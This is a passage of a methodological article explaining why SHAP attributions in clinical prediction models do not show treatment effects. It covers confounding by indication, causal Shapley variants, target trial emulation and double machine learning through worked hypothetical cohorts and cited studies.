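*Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* (Siltari, Auvinen and Murtola, 2021) describes a preliminary analysis of Finnish men with prostate cancer that nearly led to this mistake. Men who took diuretics, drugs that make the body shed water, had a much higher risk of dying of their cancer than men who took no blood pressure drugs (hazard ratio 2.61, 95% confidence interval 2.22 to 3.06). The hazard ratio was highest, at 3.17, in men who had taken a low dose for a year or less before the end of follow-up.

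If diuretics made the cancer more deadly, we would expect higher doses and longer use to do more harm. The researchers looked at each drug separately and traced the increase to furosemide and spironolactone. The men were taking these drugs because they were already dying. Doctors often give both for fluid retention, which is common in the last stage of cancer.

The published analysis, *Antihypertensive drug use and prostate cancer-specific mortality in Finnish men* (Siltari, Murtola and colleagues, 2020), covered 8,253 men, of whom 837 died of prostate cancer. It excluded spironolactone and the group of diuretics that includes furosemide. The remaining diuretics had a hazard ratio of 1.25 (1.05 to 1.49) for death from prostate cancer. With a lag of one or three years between drug use and diagnosis, the association was not statistically significant, so even the smaller increase may not be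 an effect of the drugs.

A model trained on the same pharmacy records could have predicted deaths more accurately by using late purchases of furosemide. TimeSHAP would then have correctly given those purchases a high score, but a doctor who stopped the drug in response would have left a dying patient with swollen legs without improving his chance of survival.

Data on when patients stop a drug can mislead as much as data on when they start. Siltari and colleagues explain that doctors often withdraw statins and other preventive drugs when a patient has little time left. These patients die soon after stopping, which makes continued use look protective. To avoid this, the Finnish researchers counted a man as a user from his first purchase onwards, even if he later stopped.

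A high score is no safer to interpret for an early treatment than for a later one. In the hypothetical HIV trial, the model that included the CD4 count wrongly attributed an 8-point loss to the first month's treatment and correctly attributed none to the second month's.

### Blood tests at four in the morning

A test order can record a doctor's suspicion before any treatment begins. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each test, the study measured how well the result and the timing separately predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later.

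For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a patient had the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. Most of these tests were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including some that doctors order at routine check-ups. In a second comparison, the timing of the test predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests.

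White blood cell counts show how strong this signal can be. An abnormally low or high count is usually a worse sign than a normal one, but the timing of the test can cancel or reverse the difference. The table gives three-year survival for normal results at worrying times and abnormal results at more ordinary times:

| Timing compared | Normal count, first timing | Low count, second timing | High count, second timing |
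|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am and 4 pm | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday and Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Under a day and at least a year since the last test | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order a blood test at 4 am unless they think the patient is ill. Agniel and colleagues point out that the hour of the test does not itself affect the patient's health. A model could still use the hour to make better predictions, and an attribution method would correctly give it credit. It is easier to mistake that credit for evidence of an effect on health when the 4 am entry is a drug, because drugs can affect survival.

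Models can predict well from little more than what doctors chose to do. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained on demographic and administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions, including first-day charges but no test results. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to published results for models that use full medical records. A high AUROC may therefore mean that a model has learned patterns in doctors' behaviour.

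In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used prediction tool, could identify patients with sepsis before their doctors did. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the researchers suspect that some of the data the model uses reflect doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. Feature attributions for such data would partly describe what doctors already suspected.

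The signal can also grow stronger as an illness develops. *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* examined tests for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Seven days after surgery, the odds that staff had ordered the test were six times as high for patients who developed an infection as for those who did not. If TimeSHAP gave day seven a high score in such a record, part of the score could reflect the decision to test rather than the protein level.

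This information helps prediction. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity*, a study of a hospital early-warning system, concludes that keeping the natural pattern of test orders may improve accuracy more than filling in every missing test. Removing the pattern to make attributions easier to interpret could therefore make the model worse at identifying patients in danger.

Researchers estimating a treatment effect can adjust for test timing. When the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration estimated each patient's probability of starting therapy, it included the time since the last laboratory test along with the CD4 count and the amount of virus in the blood. The weights based on these probabilities could then account for some of what test timing revealed about doctors' decisions, but not for a concern that led a doctor to start treatment and left no other trace in the record.

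## Under what assumptions can an attribution be read causally?

If the invented cohort's records include severity, marginal SHAP gives treatment a contribution of −0.05 for every treated patient and +0.05 for every untreated one. The difference, −0.10, equals the treatment effect. In a hospital that treated 90% of its patients, the contributions would be −0.01 and +0.09, and the difference would still be −0.10. Subtracting one contribution from the other removes their dependence on how common the treatment is.

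SHAP values can therefore reveal a treatment effect, but only under conditions that nobody can check by looking at the SHAP values.

### What has to be true

The model's inputs must include every confounder, or at least enough variables to make treated and untreated patients comparable. If the cohort's records leave out severity, the same subtraction gives +0.08. If they contain a marker of severity that is right for 80% of patients, the subtraction gives +0.032.

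The inputs must also exclude mediators, such as lactate in the antibiotic trial, and consequences of the outcome, such as blood glucose in the diabetes example.

The model has to be correct for both treated and untreated patients in each group, and good overall accuracy does not guarantee this. If a training algorithm dropped treatment from the cohort's model to keep it simple, the AUROC would fall only from 0.66 to 0.64, but the predicted gap between treated and untreated patients in the same group would go from −0.10 to zero.

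Positivity must hold too, since the gap otherwise depends on predictions for combinations of severity and treatment that never occur in the data.

Even if all this holds, the gap equals the effect for each patient only when the model is additive, meaning that treatment changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. Suppose the treatment instead lowers a severe patient's risk from 50% to 30% and does nothing for mild patients, whose risk stays at 20%. The average effect is still −10 points, but marginal SHAP now gives:

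| Patient | Contribution if treated | Contribution if untreated | Gap | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | −0.06 | +0.09 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Mild | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.05 | 0 |

In the SHAP values, a treatment that does nothing for mild patients appears to help them by 5 points, because SHAP averages over the two orders in which treatment and severity can be added. When treatment is added first, the difference between treating and not treating is the average effect in the whole population, −0.10. When treatment is added after severity, the difference is the effect among patients of that severity, which is 0 for mild patients. The gap between the SHAP values for treating and not treating a mild patient is halfway between these effects, at −0.05. With more inputs, the gap would mix the effects in many overlapping groups.

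### Partial dependence and adjustment

When these conditions hold, an analyst can get the average effect more simply with partial dependence, the method behind the curves for delayed admission to intensive care. In the cohort, the average prediction is 25% with every patient marked as treated and 35% with every patient marked as untreated, a difference of −10 percentage points. Partial dependence gives the same two figures when only severe patients benefit, so it does not need an additive model.

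The statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie pointed out in 2021 that the formula for partial dependence is the one that epidemiologists use to adjust for confounders, with the model's prediction in place of the observed risk:

Σₛ f(a, s) × P(S = s)

If the model is correct, the prediction equals that risk, and the formula gives the interventional average, E[Y | do(A = a)], as long as the other inputs satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. The criterion requires that none of those inputs is an effect of the treatment, and that together they block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. The cohort has one such path, treatment ← severity → death, and including severity as an input blocks it.

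Marginal SHAP also calculates the 0.25, as the value of the coalition that contains only treatment. Subtracting the corresponding value for no treatment, 0.35, would give the treatment effect. SHAP instead compares 0.25 with the average prediction, 0.30, and combines the result with a second comparison.

### Can a model at least show which inputs are causes?

Sometimes an analyst only wants to know whether an input is a cause of the outcome, not how large its effect is. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) work out when a model can be used to find this out. They switch a yes-or-no input from 0 to 1 for each patient, keep the patient's other inputs fixed and average the change in the prediction.

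They prove that this average is different from zero if and only if the input is a direct cause of the outcome, under four conditions:

- The data include every relevant variable.
- No input is a consequence of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.
- The independences in the data match the causal diagram, so no two effects cancel by coincidence.

This result is useful because it doesn't require drawing the whole causal diagram. With 40 inputs, an expert has to confirm that each of the 40 is not a consequence of the outcome, whereas putting every pair of inputs in causal order would take about 800 judgments. However, the theorem covers only direct causes. The antibiotic that saved lives by lowering lactate would score zero, so a zero does not mean that a treatment is useless.

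Hospital records never include every relevant variable, so the case with hidden causes matters more in practice. Cheng and colleagues show that a recorded variable can have a nonzero attribution score because it causes a hidden cause of the outcome, or because a hidden cause of the outcome affects it. They call the second kind of variable a proxy and accept it as a substitute for the hidden cause when explaining a model.

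In confounding by indication, treatment is a proxy of this kind. Severity leads doctors to treat, so if nobody records severity, treatment stands in for it. Treatment would then score +18 points in the cohort even if it had no effect on anyone. The score would correctly reflect something real that the model had picked up about the patients, but a doctor who read it as the treatment's effect would be badly misled.

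Some inputs get nonzero scores even though they are neither a direct cause of the outcome nor a substitute for one. Cheng and colleagues list three ways this can happen. In two of them, the input is unrelated to the outcome overall, so a simple test of association reveals the error. The third is harder to detect and can easily arise with treatments.

Suppose half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones see eager doctors, who treat 90% of their severe patients and 30% of their mild ones. The other patients see cautious doctors, who treat 70% and 10%. The records contain the type of doctor and the treatment, but not severity. Because cautious doctors need a stronger reason to treat, 87.5% of their treated patients are severe, compared with 75% for eager doctors. Among untreated patients, 25% of those who see cautious doctors are severe, compared with 12.5% of those who see eager doctors.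 The model therefore predicts a risk 3.75 points lower for an eager doctor's patient than for a cautious doctor's patient who received the same treatment.

If the treatment did nothing, 35% of patients would die whichever type of doctor they saw, and the test of association would show that the type of doctor does not matter. But the treatment works, so 29% die with eager doctors and 31% with cautious ones. The type of doctor is therefore associated with death, and the test no longer reveals the error. Seeing an eager doctor lowers a patient's risk by 2 percentage points, but only by making treatment more likely, so the type of doctor makes no difference among patients with the same severity and treatment.

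Cheng and colleagues argue that such cases are rare, because they seldom arose in randomly generated causal diagrams. But causal relationships in hospitals are not random, and doctors do differ in how readily they treat.

Their simulations also measured how well the inputs with non-zero scores matched the true direct causes. The match was generally above 90% when the data included every variable, and at worst about 84% when they hid a few variables that had recorded substitutes. With six hidden causes that had no substitute, it fell to around 70%. The printed formula for this measure must be wrong, because it can never give a result below 100%. If they meant the share of true causes that the method found, the figures do not account for false positives.

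The scores may be more useful for choosing between models. In a simulated insurance dataset, a logistic regression and a random forest were equally accurate at predicting the cost of repairing a car. The six highest-scoring inputs in the regression all described direct causes of the cost, such as the damage to the car. In the random forest, the fourth-highest was the severity of the accident, which affects the cost only indirectly. An expert who knew the direct causes would have a reason to prefer the regression.

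### Adding causal knowledge to SHAP

Another approach is to give the explanation method some of the causal knowledge that the data lack. Several versions of SHAP do this. They can be compared on the cohort's severe treated patient, whose prediction is 0.40 when the average is 0.30.

**Asymmetric Shapley values** (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) average an input's contribution over only the orders in which known causes enter before their effects, whereas ordinary Shapley values average over every order. This gives up symmetry, the property that two inputs carrying the same information get equal credit. The contributions still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

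The analyst has to supply whatever is known about which inputs cause which. In the cohort, severity influences treatment, so severity enters first. Frye and colleagues fill in absent inputs by the conditional rule, so treatment is averaged over severe patients, 80% of whom received it, and the average prediction rises from 0.30 to 0.42. Adding treatment then lowers it to 0.40, so treatment contributes 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02. This contribution is small because most severe patients get the treatment, so learning that this one did changes the prediction very little. Each value is the amount an input adds to the prediction once its causes are known.

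**Causal Shapley values** keep all the orders but change the way of filling in absent inputs. Heskes and colleagues define the value of a coalition as

v(K) = E[ f(X) | do(X_K = x_K) ]

where X_K stands for the inputs in the coalition and x_K for the patient's values of them. Janzing and colleagues also used the do-operator, but applied it to the numbers that go into the model. Here it applies to the patients' real features, so setting one feature can change others. Making every patient severely ill would therefore raise the average prediction to 0.42, as before, and treating everyone would lower it to 0.25. Treatment therefore adds 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 when it enters first and 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02 when it enters second. The average is −0.035.

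The analyst needs a causal diagram, or at least a partial causal order of the inputs and a judgement about whether hidden causes link inputs that share a place in that order. With these, the method can split each contribution into direct and indirect parts. For this patient, severity contributes +0.135, the sum of a direct part of +0.15 and an indirect part of −0.015. The indirect part arises because severe illness makes treatment more likely.

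Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with bicycle rentals in Washington on two days in 2012, one in October and one in December. Both days were about 13°C, and their model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals for each. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions to temperature in nearly the same way. The causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, because it affects the weather, and 13°C is cool for October but warm for December. Causal values show how the prediction would respond if someone could set each feature in the real world and let the consequences follow.

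**do-Shapley values** measure how much each cause contributes to an effect by dividing the outcome instead of the model's prediction. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) replaces f(X) in the formula above with the real outcome Y. In the cohort this again gives −0.035, because the model's predictions are correct.

The two methods differ when severity is missing from the records. Treatment is then the only input, and its causal Shapley value is 0.34 − 0.30 = +0.04, because the contributions must add up to the prediction minus the average. This is true even if a correct diagram shows the hidden severity. The do-Shapley value would be 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, which has the right sign, but nobody could calculate it from those records.

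*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) therefore requires a known causal diagram under which the value of every coalition is identifiable, meaning that observational data are enough to determine it. The diagram may include hidden confounders if every value remains identifiable. The data must also satisfy positivity. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), an analyst needs to check identifiability only for single variables, so 20 inputs require 20 checks instead of more than a million. In the cohort without severity, this check would fail for treatment and the analyst would know to stop, whereas the causal Shapley calculation would still return +0.04.

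**cc-Shapley values** serve a different purpose. Martin and Haufe want to know which features are relevant to an outcome, including features that the outcome causes, such as a diabetic patient's high blood glucose. do-Shapley would give glucose no credit because it does not cause diabetes. cc-Shapley uses the do-operator only on the other inputs, called the context, and merely observes the input that it is explaining:

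Added value of input i in context K = E[ Y | xᵢ, do(X_K = x_K) ] − E[ Y | do(X_K = x_K) ]

This removes the false association between breakfast and diabetes, which arises from observing the glucose reading but not from setting it. The method needs a known causal diagram and assumes no hidden confounders.

In the cohort, with severity as the context, treatment adds 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02. With an empty context, it adds 0.34 − 0.30 = +0.04, because treated patients die more often than average. The cc-Shapley value is the mean of the two, +0.01. Every cc-Shapley value includes the empty context, which does not adjust for confounding, so the result includes the misleading association between treatment and death even though severity is recorded and the diagram is correct.

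This is also the conditional SHAP value for treatment. Nothing in the diagram causes severity, so setting it and observing it have the same result. Severity gets +0.135, and the two contributions add up to 0.145 instead of 0.10. Martin and Haufe accept that their values generally do not add up, because treating the explained input differently from its context lets the method remove collider bias.

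### Why none of them gives −0.10

The three results for this patient differ only in what happens when treatment enters first:

| Method | Treatment enters first | Treatment enters after severity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Not used | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Causal and do-Shapley | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.035 |
| cc-Shapley | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The treatment effect for a severe patient is the difference between a 40% risk with treatment and a 50% risk without it. When treatment enters after severity, however, these methods all compare the 40% with 42%, the average risk of severe patients, most of whom received the treatment. When treatment enters first, the comparison is with the average for the whole population, half of whom received it. These comparisons explain why a patient's prediction differs from the average, but deciding whether to treat requires a comparison with no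 treatment.

Subtracting an untreated patient's values from the treated patient's can help here too. A severe untreated patient would have an asymmetric value of +0.08 and a causal value of +0.065, and the difference is −0.10 for both methods. With cc-Shapley, the untreated patient's value is +0.02, and the difference is only −0.01.

This comparison works only if the two patients are equally ill. A mild untreated patient has an asymmetric value of +0.02, and comparing that with the severe treated patient gives −0.04. Marginal SHAP does not have this problem in an additive model. An analyst who has the diagram, the confounders and a correct model has little reason to compute and subtract any of these values, because partial dependence already gives the effect.

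### Dividing the confounding instead

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to study confounding. Its reference is the treatment effect after adjustment for all the recorded covariates. The method measures how far the estimate moves from that reference when the analyst adjusts for only some of them, and divides the total error among the covariates.

In the cohort, the unadjusted difference in death rates is +8 points and the adjusted difference is −10, so the unadjusted figure is off by 18 points. Severity is the only covariate, so the whole error is attributed to it. Ordinary SHAP, applied to a model of the treatment effect, would assign severity a value of zero, because severe and mild patients benefit equally. Brockschmidt and colleagues point out that such explanations find variables that change a treatment's effect and can miss those that confound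 it.

They tested the method on data from a randomised HIV trial. When they altered the treatments and outcomes to create confounding, the method assigned the largest contributions to the variables they had used. With the original randomised treatment, the contributions were close to zero. They also applied it to intensive care patients, some of whom had a right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to measure pressures. An illness severity score was among the main confounders, as one would expect, and the patient identification number contributed almost nothing.

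This could help researchers decide what to measure in their next study, but it assumes that the recorded covariates are enough to remove confounding. If the cohort's records contained only the marker that is right for 80% of patients, the method would use +3.2 points as the true effect. It would attribute the removal of 4.8 points of error to the marker, but would not reveal the 13.2 points that remained.

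### Is some causal knowledge better than none?

Few hospitals could supply a full causal diagram for a model with hundreds of inputs, but Frye and colleagues argue that even a few known causal relationships can improve an explanation. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The only causal knowledge they added was that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later features that the model uses.

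Bucur (2025), who helped to develop causal Shapley values, likewise recommends using a partial diagram or estimates of causal strength when they are available. Rozenfeld argues that analysts who leave out causal knowledge still make causal assumptions implicitly. For two inputs, conditional SHAP is the average of the asymmetric values for the two possible causal directions. If treatment caused severity, treatment would enter first and contribute +0.04. In the correct direction, it contributes −0.02, so the conditional value is +0.01. An analyst who uses conditional SHAP on the cohort in effect gives the idea that treatment made patients severely ill the same weight as the correct direction.

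Two earlier examples show how partial knowledge of the causal order can help. In the antibiotic trial, where the drug's marginal SHAP value was zero, an analyst who knows only that the drug came before the lactate test can put it first. Its asymmetric value is then −0.03 for treated patients and +0.03 for untreated ones, and the difference of −0.06 is the drug's full effect. In the hypothetical HIV trial, the model falsely linked early treatment to an 8-point loss. If early treatment enters before the CD4 count, the average prediction is 60 with or without it, so its contribution is correctly zero.

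Causal Shapley values perform worse in both trials. They recover only half of the antibiotic's effect and assign early HIV treatment a contribution of −2 points. This happens because, in half of the orderings they average over, the later measurement is already fixed when the treatment is added.

However, the antibiotic and the early HIV treatment were assigned at random, so nothing had to come before them in the order, and knowing what came after was enough. In ordinary care, the analyst also needs to know and record what led doctors to treat, which is usually harder.

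Partial knowledge can also be wrong. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing asymmetric and causal Shapley values, explains that users specify the causal order themselves. For the causal version, they must also say whether hidden confounders affect each group of inputs that share a place in the order. The table shows what treatment would contribute for the severe treated patient under four different assumptions about the cohort:

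| Assumed relationship | Asymmetric value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Severity influences treatment (correct) | −0.02 | −0.035 |
| Treatment influences severity | +0.04 | −0.005 |
| A hidden cause influences both | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Each influences the other | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The model, the patient and the data are the same in every row. The asymmetric values change sign when the order is wrong. Heskes and colleagues show that they can change even when the assumed link has zero strength. In their example, a model predicts 1 if exactly one of two unrelated inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the prediction is 1, each input ordinarily gets a contribution of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input comes before the second, the asymmetric contributions become 0 and 1/2 and the causal values stay at 1/4, although the data and the model are unchanged.

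In a real hospital, the assumption in the second row of the table could be an easy mistake, or it could be correct. The first row applies if staff scored severity on admission, before anyone chose a treatment, but if they scored it a day later, the treatment may already have changed it. The recorded values of severity and treatment fit all four assumptions equally well, so the analyst would have to find out when staff recorded the score and what doctors knew when they chose the treatment.

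## What are attributions useful for, and what should answer the treatment question?

Attributions describe how a model uses its inputs, which developers need to know when they check it for mistakes. For example, in *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used the records of about 50 million Americans to train models that predict who will develop a disease within three years. They calculated SHAP values for 5,000 patients per disease and showed the highest-ranked features to a clinician, who could ask for changes before the team retrained the model.

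In the hypertension model, some blood pressure drugs had high SHAP values. People who take these drugs often have hypertension already, so the model was probably detecting existing hypertension rather than predicting new cases. The researchers had meant to exclude anyone with such a prescription, but they missed some patients because of alternative spellings, coding errors and missing links between drugs and their categories. After they removed these patients and retrained the model, its AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.922. The new model was better despite the lower score, because patients who were easy to classify had raised the old score.

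Finding this error did not require knowing what the drugs do to patients. A reader who interpreted the same SHAP values as the drugs' effects would have concluded that blood pressure drugs cause high blood pressure.

In the heart attack model, an assessment of the patient's risk of falling was one of the top predictors. Grout and colleagues suggest that the model used it as a sign of old age and frailty, and they warn that SHAP values cannot reveal the causes of an outcome. The finding is still useful to a hospital, because the model's predictions could get worse if staff began assessing every patient's risk of falling and the assessment no longer singled out frail patients.

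### Other uses that need no causal claim

A high rank can also expose an input that reveals the outcome. In *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress in ICU*, Wang, Bai and Jin (2026) trained a model on patients on ventilators to predict weakness of the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle. They defined weakness partly as the muscle thickening by less than 20% on an ultrasound scan, and the same thickening measure came first in their SHAP ranking. For modelling, they used scans from the 24 hours before doctors decided whether to take the patient off the ventilator, so the input and the outcome may sometimes have come from the same scan.

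Wang and colleagues interpret the ranking as evidence that ultrasound is a strong predictor. A developer could also use it as a reason to check the scan dates. SHAP does not identify such problems by itself, so someone has to notice that a top-ranked feature looks suspicious.

Attributions can also help developers build a smaller model. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients using pseudo-dynamic data*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) predicted deaths among 26,218 intensive-care patients with heart attacks. When predicting six hours ahead, their model had an AUROC of 0.92 with all its inputs and 0.86 with the eight that SHAP ranked highest. The eight-input version scored 0.80 on patients from a different database. A hospital can use these figures to decide whether a simpler model is accurate enough without knowing whether the eight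 inputs affect survival.

Finally, attributions can help developers notice that a model depends on current medical practice. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a "prediction paradox", in which staff use predictions to choose treatments and the resulting change in treatment makes the predictions wrong. Suppose the invented cohort's hospital has no record of severity, so its model predicts a 34% risk of death for treated patients. If the hospital started treating everyone, the model would predict 34% for every patient, but only 25% would die. The treatment's attribution of +0.04 could have prompted the developers to ask who was getting the treatment and what would happen if that changed.

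### How recent papers describe their attributions

Some clinical papers now warn clearly against reading attributions as causal effects. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied 7,773 egg retrievals for fertility treatment. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for predicting cumulative live birth rates*, they write that SHAP contributions quantify "statistical association within the model, not causal effects". The warning matters because several of their inputs are treatment decisions, including whether to transfer fresh or frozen embryos. Even their second-ranked input, embryo quality, is partly a decision, because a high-quality embryo scores 3 if transferred alone and 4 if transferred with a lower-quality one.

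Fu and colleagues promise "clinically actionable explanations" in their introduction. That phrase is fair if the action is counseling a patient about her chances, but not if it is changing the number of embryos.

In *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied 254 patients with bleeding deep in the brain. They write that SHAP "does not infer causality" and call their interpretations "hypothesis-generating". Yet they also report that a fast heart rate, a raised temperature and obesity "all elevated the risk" of a poor outcome. A busy reader could easily remember the claim about risk and miss the caveat about causality.

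Wang and colleagues come closer to giving advice. Their model also predicted delirium, and SHAP ranked the depth of sedation and the total dose of midazolam, a sedative, among the most important inputs. They suggest that adjusting these may be a "potentially modifiable leverage point", but later describe the same findings as "predictive associations rather than causal mechanisms".

Doctors can change a dose of midazolam, but the change may not prevent delirium. Agitated patients may receive more of the drug because they are already becoming delirious. The study's definition of delirium makes the drug's effect even harder to determine, because the sedation score and the drugs helped define the outcome they predicted. A patient could qualify with one positive delirium test if they also had an abnormal sedation score and needed extra medication. Wang and colleagues point out that other research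 links deep sedation to delirium. Their advice may well be right, but its support comes from that research, not from the ranking.

Mesinovic and colleagues calculated separate SHAP rankings for 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours before death. They write that these could "help prioritise interventions based on temporal risk patterns", and their discussion contains no comparable warning about causation. As death approached, low albumin (a blood protein), high lactate and low blood pressure became more important to the model than whether the patient was on a ventilator. This could help staff decide what to monitor, but it does not show that raising a patient's albumin would help, especially as the researchers suggest that low albumin may be a marker of damaged arteries. The rankings would also be hard to use for timing an intervention, because staff don't know when a patient is six hours from death.

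These four papers show that a paper can include a warning in one paragraph and still use causal language in another, but four are too few to tell how common each way of writing is.

Better reporting would help. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state the "prediction estimand", which includes the treatment conditions under which the predictions hold, such as current care or not starting a certain drug. They suggest adding this to TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models. The studies by Fu and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues both used that guideline, but developers can follow it without explaining what would happen to the predictions if treatment changed. Developers who include treatments among the inputs could also mark them on the SHAP chart and explain why doctors usually give them.

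### Do attributions at least suggest good hypotheses?

To be a useful source of hypotheses, a SHAP ranking should place the treatments that are more likely to have the suggested effect near the top. Researchers often defend these rankings as a way to find hypotheses for later studies to test, which is reasonable in principle because a hypothesis can come from anywhere. But almost any list of drugs would also supply hypotheses.

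Confounding by indication can break that link. The table covers five hypothetical drugs, each given to half the patients at a different hospital. As in the invented cohort, severe illness adds 30 percentage points to the risk of death, and nobody records which patients are severely ill. Each hospital has a model with the drug as its only input, so the drug's SHAP importance is half the size of its apparent effect.

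| Drug | Who gets it | True effect | Apparent effect | SHAP importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly severe patients | 0 | +18 points | 0.09 |
| B | Mostly severe patients | −10 points | +8 points | 0.04 |
| C | Mostly mild patients | +10 points | −8 points | 0.04 |
| D | Both equally | −5 points | −5 points | 0.025 |
| E | Both equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A research team working down the ranking would first investigate whether drug A, which has no effect, kills patients. It would then consider stopping drug B, which saves lives, and giving more people drug C, which is harmful. Of the three drugs that have an effect, only drug D, ranked fourth, has an apparent effect that matches its real one. In this example, the ranking mostly reflects how strongly illness influences prescribing, so the team might have done better by picking drugs at random.

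A ranking can still suggest something new when indication has little to do with it. Luo and colleagues found that patterns of density within the bleed on brain scans were among their model's important inputs. They suggest that these patterns may reflect uneven clotting, which laboratory researchers could investigate. Doctors don't choose the density of a bleed, so confounding by indication is not the obvious objection. But the study started with 1,215 features and only 56 patients had a poor outcome, so another group of patients might well have produced a different ranking.

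It also helps to state a testable hypothesis. "Midazolam may matter" is too vague, but "Giving ventilated patients less midazolam reduces delirium" specifies the patients, the change in treatment and the expected result, so a trial could show that it is wrong.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial is the most direct way to test such a claim. If a trial randomly assigned 500 of the cohort's patients to the treatment and 500 to no treatment, we would expect about 125 deaths in the first group and 175 in the second. Those counts would give an estimated effect on mortality of −10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −16 to −4. The researchers would not need to record severity, because random assignment would give the two groups a similar mix of patients.

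Van Geloven and colleagues write that trials are the only setting in which purely predictive methods may give valid risks with and without treatment. Even in a trial, the model has to use only inputs measured before treatment, because a later measurement such as lactate can hide part of the treatment's effect.

Trials have weaknesses too. Strict entry criteria may exclude the patients a doctor most wants to know about, and many trials are too small to estimate risks for particular kinds of patients. If participants stop taking the drug or leave the study, randomisation at the start does not guarantee a fair comparison of people who took it for a year with people who never did, so estimating the effect of long-term treatment requires causal methods even with trial data. Researchers can combine trial data with observational data to extend the results to a wider population, but they must assume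 they have accounted for the important differences between the two groups of patients.

### Emulating a target trial

When a trial would be too slow, expensive or unethical, researchers can describe the trial they would have liked to run and imitate it with existing records. Epidemiologists call this emulating a target trial. For a drug that doctors may start on the second day in hospital, it could work like this:

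1. Write down the question as a trial protocol. For example, does starting the drug on day two reduce deaths within 30 days, compared with not starting it?
2. Select patients who could have joined the trial on day two. They must be alive, have no strong reason to avoid the drug, and not be taking it already.
3. Put each patient in a group according to what the doctor did on day two.
4. Replace randomisation with adjustment for the reasons doctors had for giving the drug, using only information from before the decision.
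5. Count deaths in both groups from the moment of the decision.
6. Estimate what the risk would have been if everyone had started the drug and if nobody had.

The fifth step prevents a large error. Suppose 1,000 patients enter hospital and 100 die on the first day. On the second day, doctors give a useless drug to a randomly chosen half of the 900 survivors. In both halves, 10% then die.

| When the count starts | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients |
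|---|---|---|
| At admission | 45 of 450 (10%) | 145 of 550 (26%) |
| At the decision on day two | 45 of 450 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |

Counting from admission makes the useless drug appear to prevent more than half of all deaths. Patients had to survive the first day to receive it, so all the first-day deaths fall in the untreated group. Researchers call this immortal time bias. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend avoiding it by starting eligibility, treatment assignment and follow-up at the time of the decision. A prediction model trained from admission could have the same bias, and SHAP would then give the drug a negative contribution.

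Real treatment decisions often take longer. If doctors may start the drug at any time in the first week, a patient still untreated on day three fits both strategies. Researchers can copy that patient's record into both groups, stop following a copy when it no longer fits its group's strategy, and use inverse-probability weighting to correct for the bias from ending follow-up early.

Like other observational analyses, emulation requires comparable groups, patients with some chance of receiving each treatment, and a well-defined treatment. It mainly prevents mistakes in study design, and even a careful protocol cannot make up for a missing measure of severity.

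### Double machine learning

The fourth step, adjustment, is difficult when there are hundreds of possible confounders. Double machine learning uses flexible prediction models to adjust for them. As Dillon and colleagues describe it, the analyst trains two models on the possible confounders, one to predict the treatment and the other to predict the outcome. The analyst then tests whether the part of the treatment that the first model could not predict is related to the part of the outcome that the second could not predict.

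The cohort is small enough to do this by hand. Severe patients have an 80% chance of treatment and a 42% risk of death. For mild patients, the figures are 20% and 18%. Counting a treated patient as 1 and an untreated one as 0, and subtracting these expected values, leaves:

| Group | Treatment minus expected | Death rate minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 1 − 0.80 = +0.20 | 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02 |
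| Severe, untreated | 0 − 0.80 = −0.80 | 0.50 − 0.42 = +0.08 |
| Mild, treated | 1 − 0.20 = +0.80 | 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08 |
| Mild, untreated | 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 | 0.20 − 0.18 = +0.02 |

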